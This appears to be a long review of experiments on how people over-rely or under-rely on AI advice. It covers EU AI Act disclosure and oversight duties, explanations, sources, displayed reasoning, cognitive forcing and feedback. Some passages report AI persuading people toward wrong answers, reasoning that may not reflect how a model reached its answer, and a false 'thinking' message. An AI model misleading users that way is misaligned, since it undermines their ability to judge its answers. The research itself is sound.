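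The Commission expects that people who know they are dealing with AI will be able to calibrate their trust. The experiments in Irlenbusch's review give limited support for this. On a truck-sharing platform, drivers' response rates fell by 11% when a voice chatbot identified itself as AI at the start of a call. In another experiment, people were about as likely to follow advice encouraging dishonesty when they knew it came from an AI as when they didn't. Such a label may discourage people from using a useful service without protecting them from bad advice. It gives them no information about how often the system is right, and Article 50 doesn't require companies to provide any.

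The Act goes much further for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but these duties don't apply yet. The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires providers to give deployers, the organisations that use a system, instructions that include:

- its level of accuracy and how the provider measured it
- any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy
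- where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people, and relevant information about its training and test data

This is closer to full disclosure than to partial disclosure in Erlei and colleagues' experiment, because a provider can't report only a good test result if it knows the system does worse in some conditions. But the information goes to the deployer, so a hospital would receive it while its patients might not.

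The European Commission's text of *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires providers to enable the people who oversee a system to understand its abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop it.

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both articles. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by product-safety law, such as AI in medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The regulation also weakened employers' duty, in force since February 2025, to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. Employers must now take measures to support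 their learning.

The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how a system's design and context of use cause automation bias. The experiments also give reason to doubt that awareness is enough. In Li and colleagues' second experiment, most participants knew that the scores were off but made no better use of the AI. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training on AI but still scored lower when ChatGPT's recommendations contained errors.

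Article 14 also warns of over-reliance but not under-reliance. Overseers who have read about automation bias and expect blame for missed errors might reject good output as well. In Erlei and colleagues' experiment, participants given full disclosure relied on the AI too little even without such a warning.

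## Experiments on showing explanations, evidence and sources

Users can learn from an accuracy figure how often a system is right, but they can't use it to check a particular answer. An explanation might let them do that, because people who can see why an AI gave an answer may notice when the reasons are bad and reject the answer. Researchers were testing this idea well before chatbots became popular, and most early results were disappointing.

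### The dispute over whether explanations help

Many early experiments paired people with an AI that was much better than they were, so an explanation could improve results just by persuading people to copy the AI. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) used tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Some participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, with an AI that was right 84% of the time. Others answered the law-school admission questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed, with an AI that was right 65% of the time. About 100 people did each version of each task.

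Everyone who worked with the AI saw its answer and a confidence score, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI, and for the law-school questions it was a short written argument. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time working alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence score, and 88% when they also saw a highlighted explanation. Explanations didn't measurably improve accuracy on the other two tasks either, even when one of the researchers had written them. On the beer reviews and the law-school questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

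Bansal and colleagues also tried showing reasons for the other answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy didn't rise. In the review tasks, the AI was right in 18 of the 25 low-confidence cases, so someone who only became more suspicious in those cases would have rejected more right answers than wrong ones.

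Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that such experiments had used explanations that weren't worth checking. Reading an AI's argument about a passage takes about as much effort as reading the passage. If an AI estimates the calories in a photographed meal by listing the ingredients, checking each ingredient is about as hard as guessing the total. People would then either do the task themselves or accept the answer unchecked.

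Their five experiments, with 731 people, used mazes and a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people who saw an explanation accepted wrong answers as often as people who saw only the answer. On harder mazes, where solving the maze without help took much more effort than checking the explanation, explanations reduced over-reliance. The reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to follow. People also over-relied less when a right answer earned them more money. These results fit the rule for when a single rational user should check.

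### Explanations that let people verify the answer

Fok and Weld (2023) generalized this in *In Search of Verifiability*, arguing that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. For example, if an AI says that a maze has a way out and draws the route, a person can follow the line to check whether it crosses a wall. Computer science has many problems like this, where finding a solution takes very long but checking one is quick.

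The same kind of explanation can let a reader verify an AI's answer in one task but not in another. Suppose an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives Ulm as his birthplace. That sentence is enough for the reader to verify the answer. If the AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still doesn't know whether the reviewer went on to call the film terrible. The highlight may accurately show which words influenced the AI, but the answer may still be wrong.

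When people can verify answers, even a very poor AI is useful. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that names the right one of 1,000 categories only 10% of the time, but whose right answers are easy to recognise. A person who is right 80% of the time alone could accept those answers, do the rest unaided and be right 82% of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8). If the person couldn't verify the answers, they would do best to ignore this AI.

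To support the claim, Fok and Weld classified 29 combinations of task and explanation from earlier papers. In the five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The pair did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's answer and confidence score had been enough without an explanation. However, Fok and Weld made these judgments themselves, presumably knowing how each experiment had turned out. The maze experiments are stronger evidence, because there the researchers changed how much effort checking took and observed the effect.

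Some checks can also confirm an answer but not refute it. If the AI's route crosses a wall, that route is wrong, but there may be another way out. Similarly, an AI can give bad reasons for a right answer, and a person who rejects the answer because of them makes a mistake.

### What the meta-analyses can settle

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* summarises two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments. One found that AI help improved people's performance on average, but that showing explanations with the AI's answer helped no more than showing the answer alone. The other covered 106 experiments and found that people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

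These averages don't rule out useful explanations. If explanations help with mazes and mislead with film reviews, an average near zero describes neither case, and the average depends on how many experiments of each kind researchers ran. In Fok and Weld's list, explanations that allowed verification were rare.

The second meta-analysis sets a demanding standard because it compares the human-AI combination with whichever of the two does better alone. If a doctor is right 70% of the time, an AI 90% and the two together 85%, the combination counts as a loss, although the doctor's patients are better off than before. The result is more relevant to an organisation that already has a good system and wants to improve it by adding a human reviewer.

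### Agreement that looks like evidence

The experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* shows how an interface can raise scores without improving discernment. In it, 240 participants in Germany and Austria judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. For each of 16 cars, they saw photographs, technical details and advice from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, which was right for 75% of the cars. Some also saw a written explanation, and some saw two further assessments by the same model, one based only on the photographs and one only on the technical details. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

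| What participants saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 68% | 56% | 61.8% |
| Advice and separate assessments | 72% | 64% | 63.1% |
| Advice and explanation | 72% | 60% | 63.9% |
| Everything | 77% | 65% | 66.9% |

From the first row to the last, people followed right advice about 10 points more often and wrong advice about 8 points more often. The score for right decisions, which the paper calls appropriate reliance, rose by 5 points because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice. With an AI that was right half the time, the same changes would have raised the score by less than 1 point. All four groups would have scored higher, at 75%, by following every recommendation.

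Seeing the separate assessments changed people's behaviour only when the assessments agreed. Agreement raised the share of right advice that people followed from 71% to 80%, and the share of wrong advice they followed from 62.5% to 75%. The experimenters had selected the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether its two assessments agreed or not, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was right, though participants couldn't have known this. In a real product, agreement might be a sign of accuracy, but a weaker one than people may assume when both assessments come from one model.

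The explanations and assessments described how the AI reached its advice and added no new facts about the car. The paper compares this with an experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which showing people how a model arrived at its prediction could make them less likely to notice large errors. One possible reason is that they paid attention to the model's reasoning instead of the case.

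### Transparency, trust and responsibility

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, studied the attitudes that might connect explanations with over-reliance. Their 200 participants decided whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000, saw advice from an AI that was right half the time, and could then change their answers. About half also saw how much each feature, such as the car's mileage, had contributed to the advice. Participants then rated the AI's transparency, competence and responsibility for the outcome.

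People who found the AI more transparent also found it more competent and gave it more of the responsibility. Those who did either abandoned right answers for the AI's wrong ones more often. Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent made this mistake less often. Matschak and colleagues conclude that transparency helps people avoid bad advice, but also works against this by making them trust the AI and feel less responsible. The second effect was larger in their data.

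The evidence for this account is limited, because the experimenters controlled only whether people saw explanations. The correlation between seeing explanations and abandoning right answers was 0.105, which could easily be chance in a sample of this size. The clear results involve people's ratings of how transparent the AI was. They gave these ratings after finishing the task, so relying on the AI may have shaped them, as with Shaw and Nave's trust questionnaire. An employer could still learn from the link with responsibility, but to establish that responsibility affects over-reliance, an experiment would need to change who is responsible for the outcome.

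### Sources and contradictions in chatbot answers

Chatbots usually give reasons without being asked, and many now add links. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effects of reasons and links separately. They asked 308 people eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from an AI called Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers had prepared the answers in advance using ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither, and every participant saw all four combinations.

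| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

In the first row, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised acceptance of both, while sources raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones.

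However, sources alone aren't always the best choice. People shown both explanations and sources accepted more right answers than people shown sources alone, but also more wrong ones. Based on these figures, showing both would lead to more right decisions overall if the AI were right more than about 57% of the time. A company with an accurate chatbot could therefore justify showing both, though users would catch fewer of the chatbot's errors.

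Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, then gave the country's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. Contradictions seem to have helped people reject wrong answers, but most people missed or ignored them, even within a single paragraph. The comparison also rests on only three questions, which may have differed in other ways. None of the right answers had a contradictory explanation, so the experiment doesn't show whether contradictions would also have led people to reject right answers.

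### Whether people open the evidence

Sources help people check an answer only if they open them. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, and people opened at least one for only 26% of the answers that had them. In an earlier study by the same researchers, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT as a researcher watched, and they opened sources 64% of the time. Being watched may have made them more diligent, so people probably check less at home than in studies of this kind.

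When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had sources but opened none and 19.5% for people who had no sources. The people who opened sources may have been more careful anyway. Most of them still gave the wrong answer, although the linked pages were real and mostly accurate. This suggests that many people who open a page don't make the effort to find the relevant sentence.

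In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made the evidence easier to reach. Their 208 participants acted as fact-checkers and saw eight claims, each with an AI's verdict and its certainty as a percentage. Participants could open two short documents using buttons on the same screen. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain, and a third had no explanation. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the AI's verdict or "do more research".

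In this experiment, 64% of people opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. They used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong, and these rates didn't differ measurably between the three groups. Explanations reduced the share of people who opened every document, from 83% in the group without one to 55% and 57% in the two groups with one. Some people apparently used the explanation as a summary instead of reading the documents, but this didn't measurably increase their acceptance of wrong verdicts.

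The 37-point difference between 73% and 36% is much larger than in the other experiments with chatbots. Everyone had access to the evidence, so we can't tell from this experiment what people would have done without it. "Do more research" is also an easier choice than declaring the AI wrong, and people who choose it when the verdict is right lose only time. In trials of an earlier version, which asked whether each claim was true or false, people often read the documents and ignored the AI. Warren and colleagues then changed the question and added a five-minute limit per claim. People may hardly need the AI's verdict when the evidence is short and conclusive.

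The documents' publishers were also not named, and many participants complained about this. Some guessed at reliability from the writing style and trusted documents more when they contained statistics. Such readers could be misled by a chatbot that quotes impressive figures from a poor source.

Matching evidence to each claim may affect trust more than behaviour. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that does this for answers to questions about scientific papers. The 26 participants reported less trust in the language model with this interface than with an ordinary one, but their reliance on the model didn't change measurably. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a moderate change. The interface may also have reassured some users while alarming others who noticed errors, as the paper suggests.

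### Visible reasoning

Some language models write a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether seeing these steps helps people judge the answer. They recruited 125 people who had finished high school and gave them problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Most participants could follow the vocabulary but not solve the problems. Each judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them right, and earned $0.25 for each correct judgement.

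One group saw only the answers. A second also saw R1's full reasoning, and a third saw a summary of the reasoning instead, which is closer to what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users. The last two groups saw explanations that a different model had written afterwards. One group's explanations gave only reasons why the answer was right, and the other's gave reasons for and against it.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
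|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 6 points |
| Full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 21 points |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% | 15 points |
| Case for the answer | 74% | 58% | 16 points |
| Case for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only seeing the case for and against an answer improved their judgement. The table doesn't support this conclusion for people who saw the full reasoning. They accepted wrong answers exactly as often as people who saw nothing, and accepted many more right ones. They were as discerning as the group that saw both sides, as measured by the difference in the last column.

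Each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements by 25 people, so even the largest difference in the last column, 6 versus 21 points, could be due to chance. The two-sided explanation remains promising because it was the only one that clearly moved people towards rejecting wrong answers without making them accept fewer right ones, but the experiment needs repeating with several times as many people. In the earlier work by Bansal and colleagues, showing arguments for two answers did not work better than showing a confidence score.

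People also reacted to the reasoning much more strongly than the evidence justified. They accepted 87% of the answers whose reasoning they found helpful and 36% of the others. The published figures imply that R1 was right about 55% of the time when people found its reasoning helpful and 44% of the time when they didn't. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) summarises earlier research that also found users often rely on how plausible an explanation sounds rather than on whether it is correct.

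### Whether displayed reasoning reflects how the answer arose

Jingyi Sun's thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes three qualities of an explanation. An explanation is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer, plausible if people find it coherent, and useful if it helps them achieve their goal. It can have any one of these qualities without the others. For example, a model might choose an answer because of a hint in the question, then write out a coherent derivation that doesn't mention the hint.

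Palod and colleagues cite research in which models' written reasoning did not always match how they reached their answers, and in which whether the steps were correct was only loosely related to whether the answer was. The summaries of this reasoning that companies display are even further removed from the computation, because they can leave out the step that went wrong.

Most users don't seem to know that a language model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT. Nine thought its explanations described, at least partly, how it had reached its answers, especially when the explanations came with sources or in numbered steps. Three people who knew a lot about language models firmly disagreed. One described the model as "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation".

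Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants agreed 57% of the time for R1's own reasoning and 83% of the time for the one-sided argument. A different model had written that argument after R1 had finished, so it could not have been a record of R1's process. Product teams that select explanations by asking users what helped them understand the AI may therefore choose the less faithful ones.

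Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision. If a proof is valid, a reader can accept its conclusion however the model found it. This is right when readers can verify the answer, but faithfulness matters more when they can't. A radiologist who sees that an AI based its cancer diagnosis on a mark outside the lung has good reason to distrust it, but only if the AI actually used that mark. Faithful explanations may also help people learn, over months, where a system tends to fail, which half-hour experiments can't measure.

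### Which explanations go with better discernment

In these experiments, the best predictor of whether explanations, evidence or sources help people judge an AI's answer is how easily people can check the answer against something other than the AI's own account. They can easily check a route through a maze, or a factual claim when a short document settles it. Checking links takes more work, since the reader has to open them and find the right passage. The experiments on mazes and links provide the strongest evidence, because the researchers varied how easily people could check the answer and measured the effects on right and wrong answers separately.

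People rejected more wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, though this result comes from three questions. They may also have rejected more when the explanation included the case against the answer, but that result comes from a small group. Kim and colleagues suggest that software that highlights contradictions might help the many readers who overlook them, but they haven't tested it.

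Fluency, users' own ratings of helpfulness, and a display of agreement between parts of one system are poor guides to whether an explanation helps users. Before running any experiment, a designer could take a wrong answer with its explanation and ask whether a typical user could find the error in much less time than it would take to do the task alone.

Many of the decisions for which organisations want explanations fail this test, however the explanation is designed. Nobody can check today whether a borrower will repay a loan in five years, and of two applicants with identical files, one may repay and the other default. An explanation can reveal that the AI used a false income figure or a legally forbidden factor, which is a good reason to require one. But if the facts in the file are correct, the explanation gives a loan officer little basis for telling which of the AI's forecasts will be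 wrong.

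## Experiments on making users think before they accept an answer

Many people don't open the evidence behind an AI's answer even when it is one click away. Some researchers have therefore tried to change what users do instead of giving them more to read. An interface can make users give their own answer first, wait, or weigh evidence without seeing a recommendation. An employer or school can warn people about AI, train them, or tell them when the AI was wrong. Any of these might reduce over-reliance only by making people suspicious. If so, people would also reject more correct answers.

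### The original experiment on cognitive forcing

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied an idea from medicine to AI advice. Doctors already had checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt hasty judgements. The researchers suspected that people seldom analyse each of the AI's explanations and instead form a general rule about when to follow its advice.

Their 199 participants, whom they found through the online task marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, looked at photographs of meals. For each meal they chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary versions, its suggestion and explanation appeared at once. In the three cognitive forcing versions, participants either:

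- chose for themselves, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer
- clicked a button if they wanted to see the suggestion
- waited 30 seconds for it, supposedly while the AI processed the image.

None of the three did measurably better than the others, so the table combines them. It covers only the choice of which ingredient to remove, and the last row is calculated from the published averages.

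| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right choice when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48%, but overall performance didn't measurably improve. This may be because people also seem to have rejected more right suggestions (last row), which were three times as common as wrong ones. On these figures, people did become more discerning, because the gap between how often they followed right and wrong suggestions grew from 8 points to 19. But if the AI had been right more than about 80% of the time, the same changes would have lowered overall accuracy. That threshold is a rough estimate, since the drop from 72% to 67% in how often people followed right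 suggestions could easily be chance.

Buçinca and colleagues report, based on correlations between ratings and performance, that people gave the worst ratings to the versions that reduced over-reliance most. On average, people found the forcing versions more complex but wanted to use them almost as much as the ordinary ones (3.62 against 3.78 out of 5, a difference that could be due to chance). People who catch an AI's mistakes also have good reason to like it less, which may explain the correlations.

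Participants also filled in a questionnaire on how much they enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. In the half who enjoyed it more, forcing raised the share of fully right answers (both the ingredient and its replacement) from 2% to 11% when the AI was wrong. In the other half, the share rose from 3% to about 6%, which could be chance. For the choice of ingredient alone, the benefit was much more even, at 21 points in one half and 17 in the other. The half who enjoyed thinking more liked and trusted the forcing versions less than the ordinary ones, while the other half rated them about the same.

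### Later tests of forcing and of longer thinking

Cognitive forcing has not always worked. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people low in need for cognition. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work suggesting that forcing can make automation bias worse.

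The evidence on having people answer before they see the AI's recommendation is also mixed. Buçinca and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which people made better decisions this way. But in the re-arrest experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, answering first seems to have made people more cautious in general, not more discerning.

The effect of cognitive forcing may depend on what users have to think about. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI first set out a plan and then produced a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some answered "what if" questions about how the result would change if a key step were different, and some did both. Questions about assumptions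 reduced over-reliance most, without adding mental effort, and combining the two kinds of question did not help further. Participants nevertheless thought the "what if" questions were more helpful.

All these designs aim to make people think longer, and Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, examined whether longer thinking goes with better judgement. The 52 participants diagnosed an invented bone disease in computer-generated creatures, first alone and then with an AI that was right in 28 of 40 cases. One group had a £1.50 bonus at stake and read that the disease was mild. The other had £4.50 at stake and read that it was life-threatening.

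With the AI's help, the high-stakes group took longer over each case but accepted more wrong diagnoses. In the low-stakes group, slower decisions were associated with rejecting the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong, which fits suspicion rather than discernment. An extra standard deviation of time roughly tripled the odds that people kept a right answer against wrong advice, but it cut by about 40% the odds that they accepted right advice after answering wrongly themselves. The estimates imply that extra time made almost no difference to whether people in the high-stakes group resisted wrong advice.

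Johnson didn't control how long people took, and people probably spend longer on cases they find hard. The result is still evidence against assuming that slower users are more careful. It also contrasts with Shaw and Nave's experiment, where payment and feedback together improved discernment. Johnson's participants learned the right answers only during practice, and may have had little else to guide them when they doubted themselves.

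### Intervening only when trust is very high or very low

Cognitive forcing slows down every decision, including those users would have got right anyway. Buçinca and colleagues suggested using it only where it was likely to help. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested one way to do this, intervening only when a user's trust was unusually high or low.

Each participant worked through 30 problems. For each one, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, gave a final answer, and learned whether they and the AI had been right. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Laypeople with a university degree, 30 in each group, answered school science questions with two options and were right 67% of the time alone. Doctors, 20 in each group, diagnosed invented patients from their symptoms and were right 74% of the time alone. The simulated AI was right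 71% of the time when its confidence scores were accurate. Some of the laypeople instead had an overconfident version that was right 64% of the time.

In a first study without interventions, doctors relied on the AI more when they trusted it more. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

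In the next experiments, when a user's trust was below 5, they also saw a short explanation supporting the AI's answer and had to wait 15 seconds before deciding. When it was above 8, they saw a counter-explanation, which gave one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong. GPT-4o had written both kinds of explanation in advance. The table compares these users with others who got no explanations, and gives the range of results across the three settings (laypeople with each version of the AI, and doctors).

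| Intervention | Fall in the targeted mistake | Fall in total inappropriate reliance | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting explanation at low trust | 13–31% (rejecting right advice) | 9–38% | 10–19% |
| Counter-explanation at high trust | 10–23% (accepting wrong advice) | 19–36% | 8–20% |

The paper's headline figure, a reduction of "up to 38%" in inappropriate reliance, is therefore the best of three results for supporting explanations. It covers only moments of low trust and problems on which the user and the AI initially disagreed, so it is not a 38% fall in all of a user's mistakes. Total inappropriate reliance is the share of right advice people rejected plus the share of wrong advice they accepted, so it can exceed 100%. The main text doesn't state whether the reduction is relative or in percentage points.

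These results are better evidence of discernment than those of Buçinca and colleagues. With counter-explanations, the combined total of wrong advice accepted and right advice rejected fell by as much as 36%, while acceptance of wrong advice fell by at most 23%. In at least one setting, then, people must also have rejected right advice less often.

The timing of explanations also mattered. Showing supporting explanations on every problem made doctors less accurate than showing none. Counter-explanations also helped less when shown on every problem than when shown only at high trust, and with the overconfident AI, showing them on every problem left highly trusting users worse off than showing no explanations. Users made the best decisions overall when Srinivasan and Thomason showed supporting explanations when trust was low and counter-explanations when it was high.

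Researchers then tested pauses with laypeople. When trust was high, making users wait ten seconds after seeing the advice reduced over-reliance and improved their decisions. When trust was low, showing a ten-second message that the AI was "thinking" did not help. The message was false, because the AI did no extra reasoning.

In a last experiment, 60 laypeople used a real language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and half of them saw explanations adapted to their trust. When their trust was low, this half rejected 44% of right advice, compared with 65% for the other half. When their trust was high, they accepted 42% of wrong advice, compared with 56%. Their accuracy at times of low or high trust was 68%, compared with 58%. The total in this experiment fell from 83.5% to 68.2%, a drop of 15 points, or 18% in relative terms.

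Supporting explanations came with a 15-second wait, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the wait. The comparisons at low or high trust are not fully randomized, because an intervention can change who feels high or low trust later, and users who are often distrustful supply most of the low-trust cases. The doctors' low trust wasn't clearly a mistake, since they were slightly more accurate than the AI.

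Developers would also need to measure how much users trust their product. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from users' recent results with the AI, but the estimates correlated only moderately with the trust users reported (0.25 to 0.51). None was good at detecting very high or low trust. The alternative is to ask users after every answer, which few would put up with for long. Srinivasan and Thomason also warn that developers could use this information to manipulate people, and recommend telling users that the system tracks their trust.

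### Evidence without a recommendation

In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a more drastic change called "evaluative AI". The system gives users evidence for and against each likely option instead of recommending one, and users decide what to look at. For example, a doctor would see what supports and what contradicts a diagnosis of influenza and one of dengue.

In an early test, *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) by Le and colleagues, people classified house prices as low, medium or high. They made better decisions with evidence alone than with a recommendation, and took no longer. They also used the evidence more often.

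*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) did not find this benefit. In its experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated the chance that each of four strangers earned more than the median income, given 20 facts such as age and education. The score is the average squared error of these estimates, so lower is better. Always answering 50% would score 0.25.

| What participants saw | Error | Seconds per estimate |
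|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evaluative AI (evidence behind buttons) | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in error could be due to chance, but people who saw any evidence took measurably longer than those who worked alone. Only 63% of the people with evaluative AI opened all the evidence for every stranger. In the house-price experiment, some of the evidence was visible from the start, which may partly explain the different results. Kornowicz's participants also had no experience of the AI being right, and they made only four estimates.

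Miller later tested the idea with Michaela Benk in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), which asked 290 people in the United Kingdom whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity (the ability to tell real themes from false ones) differed measurably between people who had recommendations, people who explored evidence without a recommendation, and people who had no AI. Exploring evidence took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for a plain recommendation.

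People given AI recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present, while people who only explored evidence kept roughly the same standard as those without AI. Benk and Miller call this shift a "hidden bias" and note that it could lead to more false accusations in a criminal investigation.

Whether the shift is harmful depends on the task. People without AI were very reluctant to say a theme was present, so recommendations moved them closer to a neutral standard. If missing a theme is as bad as inventing one, the lower standard might be an improvement. The measure also concerns themes in puzzles, not willingness to accept AI advice, so it doesn't show that evidence alone would help people reject an AI's mistakes.

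### Learning from the AI's mistakes

Forcing people to think can't give them knowledge they lack, but feedback might teach them over time how far to trust a system. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this with students, who first answered 30 two-choice questions on science, logic and probability. Each student then discussed five of these with an AI, usually for a minute or two, and could change their answers. The researchers told the AI which answer to argue for.

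In the first four conversations, the AI was always right for some students and always wrong for others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student's first answer. In the first two experiments, the final question was one students were unsure about, and the AI argued for the right answer about half the time. In the third, it was the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the AI always argued for a wrong answer. The table shows how many students the AI persuaded.

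| Final question | Feedback | AI right four times | AI wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure (first experiment) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure (second) | No | 90% | 89% |
| Sure and correct (third) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Sure and correct (third) | No | 38% | 48% |

Students learned how much to trust the AI only if someone told them the right answer after each conversation. Without that feedback, four wrong answers in a row from the AI did not measurably reduce their trust in it, even though they had felt confident about those questions.

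Feedback improved the calibration of students' trust in the AI but not their discernment. In the first experiment, the AI was no more persuasive on the final question when it argued for the truth (76%) than when it argued for a falsehood (82%), and students' accuracy was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it. In the third experiment, feedback showing that the AI had a good record made students more likely to accept the one wrong answer that followed. The AI talked 67% of these students out of a correct answer, compared with 38% of those who had no feedback.

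But it was sensible for those students to defer to the AI, even though doing so failed in the one case the experimenters had chosen. By design, two of the students' first four confident answers had been wrong, while the AI had been right all four times.

Students showed some discernment on questions where they had a confident view. In the first conversation of the first two experiments, when they knew nothing of the AI's record, the AI persuaded 84% of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. This gap had disappeared by the final question. Students were unsure of the answer to that question, and so had less knowledge to test the AI's arguments against.

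Trust started high and fell when students learned of errors, although Jones and colleagues had expected it to start low and grow as the AI proved reliable. With feedback, the share of students persuaded by an AI that disagreed with them fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth when the AI was always wrong, and from 77% to 54% when it was right half the time. The share rose from 80% to 95% when the AI was always right. Without feedback there was no clear trend.

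*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) describes work by Han and Ko in which obvious errors caused sharp drops in trust that later corrections partly repaired. A sharp drop can be reasonable, because one error in five answers is strong evidence against a user's belief that a system is almost perfect. But it is an overreaction if the user then abandons a tool that is still more accurate than they are. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites a study by Zhuoran Lu and Ming Yin in which people with little feedback used rules of thumb that could produce too much reliance or too little.

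Outside the laboratory, people often don't get prompt, clear feedback. An organisation could provide it by regularly giving staff a few cases with known answers, including some that the AI gets wrong. The results of Jones and colleagues suggest that this would teach staff how much to trust the tool overall, but not necessarily which of its answers to doubt.

### Warnings and training

Many chatbots display a general warning that they can make mistakes. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) notes that the same standard disclaimer often appears with many kinds of answer, and describes its effectiveness as uncertain. A warning attached to every answer can make users more cautious in general, but it doesn't help them tell which answers are wrong. In the first two experiments by Jones and colleagues, all the students read that their adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically.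 Without feedback, an AI that had been wrong four times still persuaded 89% of them. The warning wasn't enough to prevent this, though it may have had some effect, since there was no group without the warning for comparison.

More specific warnings can also misfire, as when people overcorrected after Li and colleagues told them that an AI was overconfident.

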